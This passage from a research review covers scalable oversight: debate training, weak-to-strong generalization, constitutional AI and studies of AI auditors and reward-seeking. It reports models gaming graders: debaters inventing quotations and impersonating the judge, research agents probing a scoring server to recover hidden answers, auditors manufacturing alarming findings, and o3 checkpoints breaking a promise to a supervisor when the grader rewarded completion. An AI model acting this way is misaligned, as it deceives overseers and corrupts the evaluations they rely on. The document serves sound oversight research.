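Debate achieved this without making both sides honest. Bob's usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that mattered. Because the reward was for winning, Bob almost stopped conceding and learned to quibble over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Alice's accuracy fell, but a rebuttal from Alice restored most of it, even though the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations. Rebuttals made no difference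 with the normal judge, which fits Elasky and colleagues' result.

The method also depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think players in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They contrast their result with a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which solutions improved but the critic learned to mislead the judge.

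They disagree with Arcadia Alignment about whether the critic needs training. In their preliminary runs, debate against an untrained critic did no better than AI feedback, so they regard training both sides together as essential. The difference may come from how much optimization pressure the proposer was under. Arcadia's proposer could only choose, separately for each problem, among solutions it would have written anyway. A proposer trained with reinforcement learning can discover a trick such as impersonating the judge and then use it on every problem, and an untrained critic may not be able to counter it.

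In two further tests, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the known answers to train Bob alone. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions fairly well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but made slow progress when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. A critic may therefore be able to tell right solutions from wrong ones and still struggle to convince the judge, which suggests that one part of Elasky and colleagues' condition can hold without the other.

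### Which parts of the theory these experiments tested

The proofs apply to debates in which the debaters play well, the honest side is free to defend the truth, and the judge settles one small step. Most of the experiments lacked at least two of these features.

| Experiment | Trained on the judge's verdicts | Debaters choose what to defend | Judge settles a single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | No | No | No |
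| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues | No | One side, in some tests | No |
| Elasky and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Carro and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Yes | Alice only | No |

The last column matters most. In these experiments, the judge reads the whole exchange and decides who is right overall, whereas OpenAI's 2018 proposal had the debaters narrow their dispute to one simple claim. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the original protocol is stricter. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes dropping the narrowing on purpose. This should make debates less brittle, but it makes some questions extremely laborious to settle and perhaps others impossible.

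In the mathematics debates run by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Bob may point to a real mistake in Alice's solution, but a flawed solution can still end in the right answer. The judge has to rule on the answer, so it may need to solve the problem itself. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge would only have to check the step that Bob named, and Bob could not make long or emotional critiques.

A null result from one of these experiments therefore does not count against the theorems, nor does a gain confirm them. None of the experiments tested the proofs' clearest prediction, that longer tasks need no more human judgement than shorter ones. The training experiments also rewarded debaters for winning, which Lechner and colleagues have shown does not guarantee correct answers even in theory.

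The experiments test the informal claim behind debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and that this advantage grew with their skill. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found the same advantage for all five of their debaters, but it grew only slightly with skill on hidden-text tasks and showed no clear trend on the others. The evidence supports the claim for today's models on questions with definite answers, but gives much weaker support to the hope that stronger debaters will make the truth easier to identify.

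Elasky and colleagues' condition closely resembles two assumptions that theorists had already stated, that the opponent can find the flaw and that the judge gets the disputed point right. Theorists had therefore identified in advance what debate would need, but researchers had to run the debates to learn that gpt-oss-20B would stop checking solutions once it heard a critic and that Gemini 3 Flash would keep checking them.

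A fair test of the theory would measure its assumptions separately. Researchers could take long tasks with a known error and measure how often the critic finds it and how often the judge rules correctly on that step alone. If both succeed 95% of the time, a debate that narrows to one step should expose at least 90% of the errors, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. A much lower figure would count against the claim that the proofs describe real debates.

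## Weak-to-strong experiments, their benchmark and the theories that followed

Weak-to-strong research began with experiments, unlike debate research, where a theorem came first and most of the experiments followed. Burns and colleagues introduced the weak-to-strong method in 2023 with measurements and an intuition about why it worked, but no mathematical explanation, and theorists have since proposed several.

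### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, trained only to predict text, as both the small supervisors and the large students. Pre-training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pre-training the smallest. With the largest gap between the two, a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised one about as capable as GPT-4.

They scored the results by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

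PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the supervisor's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the supervisor's labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy when trained on correct answers instead. If these are 60%, 70% and 80%, the student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is only as accurate as its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. The PGR is negative if the student is less accurate than its supervisor.

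Burns and colleagues tried three families of tasks, with very different results:

| Task | What the student had to do | PGR with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Answer two-option questions on ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence |
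| Chess puzzles | Find the best first move | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Predict which answer people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the answers |

Reward modelling is the task closest to real oversight, because a reward model supplies the reward when developers train a chatbot on human feedback. The method did worst on this task. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

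The paper's most successful improvement was the auxiliary confidence loss. Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it disagrees with a weak label. The confidence loss adds a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when that prediction contradicts the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training, perhaps because their own predictions were less reliable.

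Burns and colleagues found no single improvement that worked on all three families of tasks. For chess, they had the weakest model supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervised the next. This helped when the overall gap was large, but made little difference on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the answers, without showing it which ones people preferred. This raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

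The gains depend on the student not fitting its training labels exactly. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain training should produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of 0. They saw signs of this when the gap between supervisor and student was large: the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to the PGR, but finding that moment requires correct answers.

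Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. That is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues list two differences from the supervision of superhuman systems that could make their results too optimistic:

- **Imitation may be easier in future.** Models that learn from human writing become good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. The students in these experiments had no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of small language models.
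- **The students may have seen the answers.** Text on the internet contains human-level answers to many questions like those in the tests. It may contain no examples of superhuman skill, which could then be harder to elicit.

They addressed the second difference with one experiment on images. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised much stronger models that had learned from pictures without labels. These models still became considerably more accurate than AlexNet.

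Burns and colleagues also measured how accurately a reward model predicted people's preferences without training a chatbot against it, which is part of the process they hoped to improve. Their results therefore show the effect of a growing capability gap, but not the effect of training harder against the reward model.

### What a single score makes possible

Measuring PGR requires no human judges. Researchers can choose any two models and any task with known answers, train overnight and compare the result with last week's. They can also plot PGR against the size of the gap between the models, which is much harder to do with people because their abilities span a narrow range.

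A common score also makes results easier to check. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the basic experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B and found consistent gains on 21 language datasets. Most of the modifications it tried did not help, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent benefit. The basic effect therefore seems reliable, but the jump from 0.25 to 0.8 may depend on the models and on a very large gap between them.

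Because PGR is a ratio, it can exaggerate small differences. If the supervisor scores 78% and the ceiling is 80%, one extra point of accuracy adds 0.5 to the PGR, and that point could easily be noise. PGR is informative only when the ceiling is well above the supervisor's score.

### Nine AI agents improve the score

AI agents can also do the research when results are scored automatically. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base. Both were small enough that each training run took less than two hours.

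The main task was to decide which of two chat responses was better. The training examples came from the public collections HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The agents' score also counted performance on two other collections, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so that a method had to work beyond its training data. Wen and colleagues reserved two more tasks for later checks, judging whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct and whether computer programs were.

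For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR on the chat task was 0.23.

Each agent had its own workspace and could share findings and code with the others. Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from these workspaces. An agent could send its predictions to a server as often as it liked, and the server returned a PGR. Each agent also started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they reached nearly three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The agents were also less effective when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps.

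The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The result shows that agents can improve this score cheaply. It is less fair as a comparison between people and AI, because the two researchers only tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and had far more hours. People might have scored much higher than 0.23 with more time.

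One of the agents' methods, called EM posterior, scored 0.78. It corrects the weak labels before the student learns from them:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which response is better. Repeat the question with different wording and with the responses in the opposite order, and record how strongly the model prefers one of them.
2. Estimate how reliable the weak model is on each kind of example. The clues are its own confidence, the strength and consistency of the strong model's preference, and whether the two models agree.
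3. Combine the weak label with the strong model's preference to get a probability that each response is better.
4. Train the strong model on these probabilities. Use the trained model to estimate the weak model's reliability again, correct the labels again, and repeat once more.

Suppose the weak model prefers response A and is right 70% of the time on pairs like this one. If the strong model initially gives A a 20% chance of being better, the combined probability is about 37%, so the corrected label favours B. If the strong model instead gives A a 50% chance, it adds no information to the weak label and the combined probability stays at 70%.

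A simpler method scored 0.68. It trained the strong model on the half of the examples the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. Several of the higher-scoring methods, like EM posterior, used the strong model's outputs or internal activity to decide which weak labels to trust. They applied the intuition of Burns and colleagues that the strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge.

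### Testing the methods elsewhere

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat task to mathematics and code, adjusting settings but leaving the methods unchanged. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much poorer for code.

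EM posterior gained only half a point, within the noise, on Claude Sonnet 4. That trial used comparisons between more and less helpful chat responses.

Wen and colleagues explain that Sonnet 4's base model had only weak preferences between the responses in the production data. As in the example with a 50% chance, the method then had almost nothing to correct the weak labels with. They had asked the model to choose A or B in one word, without reasoning first, and a better way of asking might have drawn out stronger preferences. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were found on.

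This is only one attempt with one method. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as EM posterior, which scored 0.78, while the best method scored 0.97. Nobody has reported how the best method would perform on a production model.

Still, the score of 0.78 did not predict the failure. The researchers might have predicted it by checking, before training anything, how informative the base model's preferences were on the production data. The poor transfer to code had already shown that a method can fail when the strong model's initial answers are weak. The 2023 results were also a warning, since plain weak-to-strong training had done worst on OpenAI's own preference data.

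Later work gives some reason to expect better transfer. Anthropic (2026) reported in August that agents had found ways to reduce other alignment failures, and that these methods carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In an early trial, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then came close to the released model on alignment tests. The agent worked directly on the large model, so no method had to transfer from a small one. But this approach only works where researchers can already score the large model's behaviour.

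### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their PGR without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the weak model. On code, agents ran the programs against tests and read off the results. They also grouped solutions by the language model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct answers.

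Other agents exploited the scoring server by changing their answer to a single question, submitting again and checking whether the PGR went up, which revealed the correct answer. They did this for the questions they were least sure about. Some agents trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, kept the version that scored best, and used it to train the next generation.

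Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked the old ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says the researchers detected the cheating and disqualified those entries.

Even without cheating, 800 hours of submissions to the same server will favour methods that happen to suit its test questions, so the best method would probably score below 0.97 on new data. The scores of 0.94 and 0.47 are more reliable because the agents had not developed the method on those tasks. Testing on different questions is not always enough, though, because some tricks that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code training data also worked on the separate test data.

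### How disagreement can measure the gain

The experiments showed that students often surpass their supervisors, but did not provide a way to predict by how much. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, under certain conditions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree, which they call the misfit.

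Suppose three essays have true scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the supervisor gives them 3, 1 and 5. The student can only produce scores that lie on a straight line, so it cannot copy the supervisor exactly. Its closest fit is 2, 3 and 4.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Supervisor | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Student | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

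The average squared difference between the student and the supervisor is 2, which is exactly how much lower the student's error is than the supervisor's. The supervisor scored essays one point too high on average, and its scores also zigzagged. The student copied the overestimate but could not represent the zigzag.

The proof uses the geometry of right-angled triangles. The student's answer is the closest to the supervisor's among all the answers the student can represent. Moving from the supervisor's answer to the student's removes error without adding any if three conditions hold. The task must be to predict a number with squared error as the measure, the set of answers the student can represent must be convex (any average of two answers in the set is also in it), and the true answer must be in the set. A more general version allows the last condition to hold only approximately and the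 data to be limited, but has extra error terms.

The result depends mostly on the condition about the truth. If the true scores were 3, 1 and 5, the supervisor would be perfect and the student would be worse by 2, but their disagreement would be the same. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the strong and weak models in their experiments, the misfit indeed matched how much worse the student did than its supervisor, instead of how much better.

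"Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested its theorem on artificial data, molecular property prediction, and the scoring of essays and of French reviews of public services. The student's gain over its supervisor was generally close to the misfit, which measures how far the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels. The paper also used the theorem to choose among eight supervisors, subtracting the misfit from each supervisor's error and picking the lowest result. On two of the three molecular datasets, this rule picked the supervisor that produced the best student. On the third, FreeSolv, it picked the one that produced the fourth-best.

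The exact numbers were less reliable than the ranking. For all eight supervisors on the Lipop dataset, the student's error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit. On another dataset, the subtraction gave negative values, which are impossible for a squared error. The extra error terms in the general theorem can account for this, but they make it hard to forecast the size of a gain precisely.

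The original theorem did not cover classification, although most of the 2023 tasks were classification tasks. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to the loss function normally used for classification. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on a classifier's error and finds that they depend mainly on the quality of the weak model and on whether the student trains for too long. Both findings agree with what Burns and colleagues observed.

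*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, November 2026) explains why accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing a supervisor. It constructs two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The results differ because a student filters out only the mistakes it cannot represent.

Li and Cai also prove that, in general, data without correct answers cannot show whether the student has improved. In the essay example, the student and supervisor give the same scores whether the true scores are 1, 2 and 3 or 3, 1 and 5, so nobody could tell from their scores which set is true. Burns and colleagues had asked in 2023 whether researchers could estimate a student's errors without labels. For the simplified learners that Li and Cai study, researchers cannot do so unless they know more about how the supervisors learned.

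The amount of missing information may be small. When researchers choose among several supervisors, the number of correct labels they need depends on how many questions about the supervisors remain open, not on the size of the student. A developer might manage with a modest set of answers that experts have checked very carefully, but even a modest set is impossible to get for a task that nobody can check.

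### Pre-training and knowledge the student already has

The misfit theorem assumes that the strong model can represent the truth. Two papers from May 2026 try to explain where that ability comes from and how weak labels bring it out.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, represent a concept as a direction in a high-dimensional space, and training turns the student towards that direction. In 10,000 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to the target, with a typical correlation of about 0.01. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that, when the concept is hard and data is limited, a student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct answers.

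Pre-training gives the student a better starting direction. If that direction is close enough to the target, the weak supervisor's labels pull the student toward the target. The student then improves until this pull is no stronger than the supervisor's bias. The theory therefore predicts that weak-to-strong training fails without enough pre-training and otherwise succeeds up to a limit set by the supervisor.

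Yao and colleagues tested this on pre-training checkpoints of two open models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. Smaller models from the same families supplied labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The earliest checkpoints, such as the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform their supervisor. Later ones improved and then levelled off, as the theory predicted.

The agreement is real, but the test was easy to pass, because most theories would predict that a model that has barely started pre-training will do badly, whoever labels its data. A more specific finding was that weak-to-strong performance depended on how well a linear classifier could read the concept from the model's internal activity. This predicted success better than the model's pre-training loss did, and on one dataset it explained about 90% of the variation for Pythia. But a strong relationship is unsurprising, because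 the student in these experiments was a linear classifier on top of the fixed model.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study how weak labels bring out a feature that the strong model represents only roughly. In their setup, pre-training has narrowed the feature down to a small region of the strong model's internal space but has not identified its exact direction. The strong model generates examples from that region, the weak model scores them, and the strong model uses the scores to find the direction. The number of training steps depends on the size of the region, not the size of the whole space.

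They also prove that the student can keep its other features while it learns this one. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and regions of 128, training on weak labels brought the relevant neurons to an alignment of about 0.95 with the target feature after 10,000 steps, while the neurons for another task stayed aligned with their own feature. With ordinary training on correct labels, the relevant neurons had not settled after 20 million steps, and the other task's neurons had drifted towards the new feature. The comparison gives weak labels an advantage, because the ordinary training used examples from the whole space.

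This theory explains less about PGR than its subject suggests. Awano and Suzuki describe the student as surpassing its supervisor because it learns the target task and keeps skills the supervisor lacks. But their guarantee does not show that the student's alignment error on the target task falls below the supervisor's. PGR measures improvement on that task, the result that first needed explaining. They tested the theory only on artificial data.

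Pre-training may not be the only source of the effect. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a teacher and student of the same type and traces the effect to limited data. With only a finite number of the teacher's labels, the student cannot reproduce the teacher exactly. This fits Burns and colleagues' observation that too much training on weak labels makes the student worse.

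How well the teacher is trained also matters. In the simplified setting of *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), a student cannot improve the rate at which error falls as data increase if the teacher is optimally tuned, but often can if the teacher is not. Some of the gain in an experiment may therefore come from correcting avoidable faults in the supervisor, and the gain might be smaller with a carefully trained supervisor.

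Of these theories, the misfit theory made the most useful prediction. It gives a number that researchers can calculate without correct answers, and the choice of supervisor on FreeSolv showed that it can be wrong. Yao and colleagues also tested a prediction on real language models, though a less demanding one. In both cases the researchers tested their own theory and reported the test in the same paper. The misfit theory also made precise a pattern that Burns and colleagues had already found, that student models that disagreed more with their supervisors tended to gain more. None of these theories predicted the failure on Sonnet 4, and both papers from May appeared after it.

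### What a high PGR forecasts

A high PGR is good evidence that a method will work again with similar models and data, but weaker evidence that it will work on a new task. PGR dropped from 0.94 on mathematics to 0.47 on code, and the one published attempt to move a method to a production model failed.

The trend in PGR as the capability gap widens is more informative than any single score about how a method will perform at a still wider gap. In the 2023 experiments, making the student larger while keeping the supervisor the same raised the PGR on language tasks but lowered it on chess. A team that tested only one small gap could have seen good scores on both and had no reason to expect them to diverge. Even a rising trend covers only the range of models the researchers tested and the tasks for which they had correct answers.

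Nobody can calculate PGR on a task that people cannot mark, because both the student's score and the ceiling require correct answers. Developers would have to assume that a method that scores well on tasks with known answers will also work on tasks without them. The misfit theorem provides a way to check without answers, but only if the student can represent the truth, which nobody could confirm on such a task either.

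PGR is also a poor guide to how a student will perform under training pressure. Suppose a weak supervisor detects harmful outputs with 90% accuracy, the ceiling is 99%, and the student reaches 98.1%. Its PGR is 0.9, but it makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the ceiling model. That may be acceptable for a filter applied to ordinary outputs. But if developers use the student as a reward model, the system in training may learn to produce the outputs that the student misjudges. Two students with the same PGR could differ greatly in how easy their mistakes are to find and exploit.

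Researchers could directly measure how well PGR predicts whether a method will scale. They could take ten methods with a wide range of scores on small models, write down the expected ranking, and try all ten on a much larger model. They could then train a chatbot against each of the resulting reward models and have people judge its answers. If the ranking held through both steps, PGR on small models would be a useful guide to which methods are worth an expensive trial. The only published result of this kind so far covers a single method and doesn't include the second step.

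## AI feedback: evidence from training and deployed models

Of the three methods, only AI feedback is known to have reached commercial products. It did so without a supporting theorem, and it has no common score like the PGR used in weak-to-strong research. The evidence for it comes from training runs and the behaviour of released models. Most of that evidence concerns behaviour that people can still check.

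### How constitutional AI works

In 2022, Bai and colleagues began with a model that they had trained only to be helpful, so it often helped with harmful requests too. They wrote 16 principles about harm and gathered 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts and a language model wrote the rest. Training then went as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
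2. The model criticises its own answer according to a principle drawn at random. Here it notes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the harm, and now advises against the idea. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until there are four revisions.
4. The researchers train a fresh model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.
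5. The new model writes two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model receives one of the principles and gives each answer a probability of being the less harmful one.
6. The researchers train a preference model on these comparisons and on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The preference model can give any answer a score.
7. Reinforcement learning trains the model from step 4 to write answers that score highly.

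Crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and chose the better answers. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the constitutional models less harmful than models trained on human labels. The models trained on human labels often gave evasive replies to sensitive questions, while the constitutional models almost always engaged and explained their objections.

The comparison favoured the new method. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but the older models were trained on human labels collected under instructions that had probably rewarded evasion. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions. Even so, the study shows a practical advantage of AI feedback. The researchers could change what the model learned by rewriting a few principles and generating new labels, without paying people for tens of thousands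 of new ones.

Bai and colleagues found that the model's written criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and that large models did about as well when they revised their responses without writing a criticism first. The researchers kept this step partly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

Too much reinforcement learning also caused reward hacking. Over-trained models scolded users, or reassured nearly everyone who sent a provocative prompt that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues reworded the principles to discourage such overreactions and varied the principles used for labelling. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were too extreme, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%. They found these changes by trial and error, which worked because anyone who read a few transcripts could see what was wrong.

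### From one experiment to products

In 2024, Anthropic used a variant of constitutional AI called "character training" to develop traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness in its Claude 3 models. The process relies heavily on text written by models, but Anthropic stresses, in an account quoted in RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, that researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

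In June 2026, OpenAI described reinforcement learning that rewards traits such as honesty, openness to correction and epistemic humility in realistic conversations about health, law, science and other subjects. It reported evidence that this training can make models safer. No simple program can grade an answer for humility, so the grading requires judgement.

Companies also use AI judgement to test models and review the models' work. According to *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), developers of leading models increasingly rely on AI auditors to probe new models for worrying behaviour before release. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of each company's new code. It also cites the creator of Anthropic's coding tool, who describes a process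 in which reviews are automatic and people step in only for exceptions. An OpenAI researcher it cites wrote that staff have little choice but to ask another copy of a model to read what the first one produced.

The same paper claims that there is no documented case of a leading company using scalable oversight protocols in production. For debate, this fits what the companies have published. Google DeepMind's July 2026 summary presents debate as research, and the Anthropic and OpenAI documents describe graders, auditors and reviewers, but no opposing model that answers them. The claim is too broad, however, if it includes AI feedback. Bai and colleagues introduced constitutional AI as a way of "scaling supervision", and Anthropic built it into a product. Automatic code review also resembles the single independent critique that worked as well as a full debate in Elasky and colleagues' labelling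 experiments.

Wide deployment shows that AI feedback can handle a very large number of tasks at an acceptable cost, and that developers have found it useful across several generations of models. It is much weaker evidence of how well the method works by itself, because companies combine AI feedback with human ratings and with rewards from programs that check answers, and they do not release a version of the same product trained without it.

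Deployment has not tested AI feedback across a wide capability gap. Users can usually tell when a chatbot is rude, evasive or willing to help with a crime, so if AI feedback had failed badly at preventing this, developers would have heard complaints and could have changed the principles. But a subtle flaw in a long legal contract, or an obfuscated argument that fools an AI judge, might produce no complaints.

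Code may be the first large area where experts no longer have time to read what AI models write, though they could still understand most of it. In their paper on comprehension audits, Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield expect the volume of AI work to threaten human oversight long before the work exceeds expert understanding. They found that human review comments per line of code have fallen in leading open-source AI projects as the amount of code has grown. Continued use of AI reviewers in these conditions is weak evidence that they catch what matters, because fewer people are looking for what they miss.

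### Training against an AI judge

Controlled experiments can reveal problems that go unnoticed in deployment, because the researchers know the right answers. Knowing the answers let Kenton, Janzer and colleagues catch a model that had learned to impersonate its judge.

Rosu and Wang found a similar problem when they trained AI auditors. They took Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and rewarded it for investigating other models. They tried three rewards:

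| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score for how concerning the auditor's findings were | The auditor manufactured alarming findings |
| A pass or fail on models with a hidden behaviour that the researchers had planted | The auditor announced conclusions that it had not established |
| A judge's choice between two investigations of the same model in the same scenario | The auditor improved and relied more on controlled experiments |

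Training with the third reward also had to include models with no planted behaviour, because an auditor trained only on models with planted behaviours is never rewarded for concluding that a model has none. With half of the training devoted to avoiding false alarms, the small auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and still almost never raised a false alarm.

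This is a good example of empirical iteration. The researchers saw how two rewards failed and found a third that held up. But training lasted only three passes through the data, so the result doesn't show that comparisons between investigations will hold up under much stronger training. The researchers could also recognise a false finding because they had planted the real ones, whereas a company auditing a new model for unknown problems has no list of real ones to check against.

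In a toy project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on rewards from 0 to 9 that it gave its own answers, with no principles or other criteria for scoring them. Zhong ran the training 60 times with different random seeds. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each produced a model that behaved differently. Some generated claims of human-like feelings, some generated strings of hyphenated nonsense, and one wrote that its own answer was worth "a full Band 10/10".

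No company trains products this way, and a 2-billion-parameter model may be unusually easy to destabilize. Still, the experiment suggests that much of the stability of constitutional AI comes from the written principles, the human helpfulness labels and the researchers who check the results, and that an AI judge on its own may contribute much less.

### Models that side with the grader

In these experiments, the reward hacking was easy to see once researchers looked. A model that behaves well because it has worked out what its grader rewards is harder to detect. It looks the same as a model that shares the developers' aims, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

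Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish the two. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, defined reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A grader can be a program that tests code, an AI judge or a monitor that watches a deployed model, so AI feedback is one of several kinds of grader.

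The researchers changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. One copy learned from documents in which the grader rewards one style of code and some other authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
3. The other copy learned from documents with the two preferences swapped.
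4. Both copies did the same tasks. If each copy tended to follow the grader in its own set of documents, the model was siding with the grader.

The documents described only what each authority wanted and never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. The documents also had to include authorities with conflicting preferences, because in early tests that described only one authority's preference, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

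Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are versions saved at different stages of training, from a single reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more with the grader as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between two authorities other than the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little.

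They then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, which it needed to complete the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
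|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% figure was close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did little to make the model less honest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty had a larger effect, and made the model keep its promise most of the time. But honesty that depends on being graded could disappear when the model thinks nobody is grading.

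To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the cheating one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the post by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) that accompanied the paper, reports a much smaller increase in a second model, Kimi K2.5. This matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

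The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking is strong for this o3 run and uncertain beyond it. The strength of the trend varied across the coding evaluations. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that customers used. The documents described an automated grader for code, and an AI judge guided by principles might have a larger or smaller effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported a replication on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which the effect did not appear. That was a course project on a different model, trained with a different recipe, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not always have this effect.

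Reward-seeking would also weaken the evidence from deployment. A model that tries to satisfy its graders may behave well on safety tests and wherever it expects to be watched. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. OpenAI found that by the end of one capabilities run, a model's reasoning about oversight was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. Both findings make a clean record harder to interpret, though neither shows that these models would misbehave when unobserved.

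### Why a trait spreads during training

The theorems about debate predict almost nothing about training pressure. A newer group of theories is meant to address it, using mathematics from evolutionary biology.

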